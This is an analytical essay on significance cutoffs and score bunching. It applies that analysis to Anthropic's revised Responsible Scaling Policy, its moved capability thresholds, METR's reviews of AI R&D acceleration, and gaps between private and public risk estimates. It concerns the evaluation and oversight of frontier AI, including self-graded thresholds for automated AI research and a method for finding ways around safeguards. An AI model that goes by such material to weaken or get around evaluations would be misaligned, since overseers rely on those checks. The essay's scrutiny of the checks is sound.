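The best significance level also depends on the size of the study. Suppose a very large trial has an expected z-score of 5 if the drug works as planned. With a cutoff of 1.96, the trial has about a 0.1% chance of missing a drug that works as planned and a 5% chance of a significant result for a useless one. Moving the cutoff to 2.5 cuts the false positive rate to 1.2% and raises the chance of a miss only to 0.6%. In this trial, a p-value of exactly 0.05 is about 15 times likelier if the drug does nothing than if it works as planned.

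Researchers who set their own significance level may choose it after seeing the p-value. Someone with p = 0.03 can always find reasons for 0.05. Registering the level beforehand prevents this, but readers must still judge whether each justification is sound, which they wouldn't need to do if every study used the same level.

### Reporting results without two classes

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2019) object to sorting results into pass and fail at any cutoff. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, they propose reporting the p-value as a number and weighing it alongside earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and the costs and benefits.

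Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) made a similar case in *Scientists Rise Up Against Statistical Significance*, which more than 800 researchers signed. They report that about half of 791 articles in five journals wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect. They also describe two studies that both estimated that anti-inflammatory drugs raised the risk of a heart rhythm disorder by 20%. The 95% interval was 9% to 33% in the earlier study and −3% to 48% in the later one. The researchers behind the later study concluded that it contradicted the earlier one, but it was only less precise.

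Amrhein and colleagues object to cutoffs but exempt specialised uses, such as checking whether a manufacturing process meets a quality standard. Deciding whether to release an AI model is more like that check than like making a scientific claim, so their argument does not apply directly to safety frameworks.

Ioannidis (2019) gave the main reply in the title of a letter, *Retiring Statistical Significance Would Give Bias a Free Pass*. He argues that without rules set in advance, researchers can claim whatever they like. The journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* provides a partial test, because its editors banned significance tests in 2015. Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019) examined the 31 articles it published in 2016 and found that several drew stronger conclusions than a significance test would have supported. Readers mostly could not tell, because the articles lacked the necessary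 figures. This evidence comes from only one year of one journal, and the ban also covered confidence intervals, which McShane and colleagues would keep.

### Keeping tests because they can refute a claim

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends cutoffs because they make researchers name beforehand the results that would count against their claim. Researchers who cannot name any such result have not tested the claim. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if the test would probably have given a less favorable result had the claim been false.

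Mayo would have researchers report how severely the data test each claim about the size of an effect, as well as whether the result is significant. The drug trial had an estimate of 25 points and a standard error of 10. The claim that the true effect is above 5 points passes a severe test, because if the effect were only 5, the trial would have given an estimate lower than 25 about 98% of the time. The claim that the effect is above 20 points is tested less severely, because if the effect were 20, the trial would have given a lower estimate only 69% of the time.

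McShane and colleagues think the usual null hypothesis, an effect of exactly zero, is implausible in most of their fields, so refuting it achieves little. A registered analysis plan could also restrain researchers without dividing the results at 0.05. Mayo's side replies that a plan fixes the calculation but leaves the conclusion open unless it also specifies which results would count against the claim. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether researchers can be trusted to interpret a close result fairly than about the arithmetic.

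### What journals and regulators do

Institutions have mostly kept cutoffs while limiting their use. Since 2019, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has asked authors to report estimates and intervals without p-values when the study plan had no method for handling multiple comparisons. An American Statistical Association task force concluded in 2021 that properly used significance tests increase the rigor of research.

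The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally asked for two trials of a new drug, each significant at the 0.05 level. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of a significant result in its favour in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance in both. In February 2026, the agency's leaders announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Leaving aside the confirmatory evidence, this raises a useless drug's chance of meeting the standard from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. To match the older rule, a single trial would need a z-score of about 3.2, which is stricter than the 0.005 level.

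The agency's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods lets a company define success by the probability that a drug works. This doesn't remove the cutoff either. With no prior information and normal errors, requiring a probability of 97.5% gives the same verdicts as a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. The A-value that Epanomeritakis and Viviano proposed in 2026 goes further by replacing the verdict with a price for more evidence.

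### How people respond to a cutoff

If researchers and journals paid no attention to the 0.05 cutoff for p-values, the number of published results would change smoothly across it. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) examined about 50,000 tests from 641 articles in three leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05.

Selective publication could explain part of this pattern, because journals prefer significant results. Brodeur and colleagues assumed that a higher z-score never makes a result less attractive to journals. Such a preference can reduce the number of weak results published, but it can't produce a dip followed by a hump. They attributed the rest of the pattern to researchers choosing analyses that gave significant results, and estimated that this accounted for 10% to 20% of the results just past the significance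 cutoff.

Later work has partly resolved the dispute. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues studied manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*. The excess was already present on submission, and peer review hardly changed it, so that journal's editors and referees were not the main cause. Authors may still have chosen not to submit papers with weak results, a form of selective publication that can't be detected from submissions alone.

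Rounding can also make a result appear to be on the wrong side of a cutoff. If a table gives an effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the z-score appears to be exactly 2, just past the cutoff, but the unrounded figures could give anything from 1 to 5. When Kranz and Pütz (2022) allowed for rounding in a comment on a later data set from Brodeur's group, the evidence of manipulation at the 0.05 level disappeared for studies that compare changes over time between groups, but remained for studies that use an outside source of variation to estimate an effect.

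School exams give clearer evidence because the pass mark and the people who could influence the score are both known. New York's high school students take the Regents exams, and for years teachers graded their own school's papers. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found far too many scores just above the cutoffs and too few just below. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. In some subjects, the rules required schools to regrade papers that had just failed, but not those that had just passed.

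The inflated scores raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Teachers may well have thought that one point should not decide whether a teenager finishes school.

Bunching is evidence against cutoffs, because people would have no reason to push a score from 64 to 65 if nothing changed at 65. But teachers could raise scores only because they had discretion over the marks, as economists do over their analyses. After the state ended the second grading in 2011 and New York City moved grading out of students' own schools, the bunching disappeared even though the pass mark remained. If the teachers' overall judgment had replaced the cutoff, they would have kept their discretion, and the favouritism would have been much harder to detect without a line for scores to bunch at.

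Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made little difference to signs of manipulation, but trials with a detailed analysis plan showed fewer of them.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

An AI developer testing its own models is in much the same position as a teacher grading papers from their own school. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release a model beyond a capability threshold without stricter safeguards.

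Anthropic loosened its measurement rules well before it loosened its commitments. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests named in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough below the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

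Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the tests were too easy for current models, so Anthropic's verdict that month depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

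Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

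A larger sample would narrow the borderline zone around the buyer's 80% cutoff but would not narrow this one much, because most of the uncertainty here comes from differences between a test and a real attack.

Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. It said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

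The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, taking their safeguards into account.

Anthropic did not abandon cutoffs, but it greatly reduced what happens when a model reaches one. The policy still lists capability thresholds, and crossing the one for automated AI research still makes an outside review compulsory if the public Risk Report leaves out important information. The company now promises to delay such a model only in two situations:

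- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then make a strong case that the risk is contained, and the promise lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It must then match their level of protection.

If a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

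### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the rewrite in his own name. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line at which the danger would become obvious to everyone. Nine months after strengthening the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He argues that a company that stopped work on such weak evidence would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

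Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to take the drastic step of pausing or slowing down unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but the same incentive produced the bunching in New York. He expects people to write more honest Risk Reports when a particular conclusion no longer has such severe consequences.

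He also argues that a binding promise is only as good as the forecast behind it. The old policy pushed many teams to cooperate on blocking requests about weapons, because that goal was ambitious but achievable. Later goals, such as securing a model's weights against state hackers within about two years, could not be met without stopping development, and staff had no realistic plan to meet them. A commitment that turns out to be bad can waste effort or lead people to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

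### The case that a yielding commitment does not bind

The first comment under Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. The commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The policy's text had always allowed revisions, but the commenter says people who predicted that Anthropic would use that freedom were often dismissed. The commenter agrees with Karnofsky that the promised security was unachievable, and had told employees so at the time, but objects that Anthropic asked people to rely on the promise anyway.

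The general objection, which is close to Mayo's, is that a commitment matters only when keeping it is inconvenient. A company has the strongest motive to reconsider a cutoff when its models are about to reach it. If the company can change the cutoff then, outsiders learn little from the fact that no model has crossed it. Hong and colleagues could show that they had changed their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better. Anthropic can't be blind in that way, because it works with its models every day.

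Karnofsky replies that people should judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a rule is dishonourable. That works if outsiders can assess the merits, but the evidence is often confidential or ambiguous. A fixed rule is useful partly because others can check compliance without settling the underlying scientific question.

### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic revised two thresholds within five months of the rewrite. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with version 3.4.

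| Part of the policy | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: the model's ability | Can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with experts | Can replace the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
| Novel weapons: possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled or is expected to, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

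Anthropic changed the weapons threshold in May, after acknowledging that the old wording was too broad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version is strictly harder to reach. Under it, the only barrier that counts is the shortage of top specialists, but he thinks a well-funded state might succeed with second-rank virologists and a model that helped in other ways. He also objected that Anthropic's report on a new model called the change a clarification, when the policy itself called it a revision.

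He is right that the new wording demands more of the model, since significant help is no longer enough. But he overlooks the second row of the table when he calls it "strictly harder". The new threshold covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, which the February wording excluded.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on a later report, thezvi expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a model as over the line if it is obviously dangerous but technically below. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. A company would then sometimes apply expensive safeguards for no benefit, but outsiders would have evidence that it will also keep to a threshold when it matters.

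The July change settled how to count progress that AI merely sustains. Suppose AI tools keep progress at its former rate when it would otherwise have slowed to half that rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. To cross it, progress must now be at least double both the rate expected without AI's contributions and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic concedes in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

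### A factor of 1.97 against a cutoff of 2

Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its public Risk Report of August 2026. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and that the company found it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from the private figures, which happens to match the uplift for Claude Opus 4.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

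METR also spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale and nothing else is known, there is about a 40% chance that the rate had at least doubled. The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that it was about 1.7 before it included the latest unreleased ones.

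On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner recounts that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

The policy allows a verdict based on expectations, with good reason. Benchmark scores lag behind the research, so a company that waits for the ratio to pass 2 will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

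### What each side would count as evidence

Karnofsky predicted that lower stakes would make honesty easier, and the November declaration fits that prediction. Anthropic announced a crossing while the published estimates were still slightly below 2, and it would probably have been less willing to do so if it then had to stop work. Critics can reply that the declaration was easy because it required so little. They can also point to August, when the looser policy was already in force but the public report was still more reassuring than the private one.

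Karnofsky would judge the new policy by whether it gets safety work done and whether the Risk Reports are informative enough to pressure other companies to match them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives one example in his favour. The company had planned to build an internal method by January 2027 that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme, and it reports finishing in October 2026. It would count against him if the company repeatedly weakened goals because they were difficult. He admits he can't be confident the Roadmap will work as well as he hopes.

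Critics would give little weight to a company meeting goals that it chose for being achievable, especially if it also graded the result. They would be more impressed if Anthropic kept to a burdensome rule that it had set beforehand, even when its own staff thought the rule unnecessary. A case in which a rigid threshold led to expensive measures that reduced no risk, or to a biased assessment, would count against the critics. Karnofsky's account of the pressure is testimony of this kind, but he doesn't report that the pressure changed any verdict.

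Anthropic has also slowed down without a threshold requiring it. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports a six-week delay to its new models, planned until January and open to extension after that. Supporters of flexibility can cite the delay as a precaution that no rule had foreseen, while critics see a decision that the company was equally free not to make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still opposes a pause but wants legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would also bind competitors, so Anthropic's objection to stopping alone would not apply.

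Another option, as in the New York reform, is to keep the cutoff and have someone else do the grading. METR's review was a step in that direction, but Anthropic still decided whether its threshold had been met and how much of METR's evidence the public could see.
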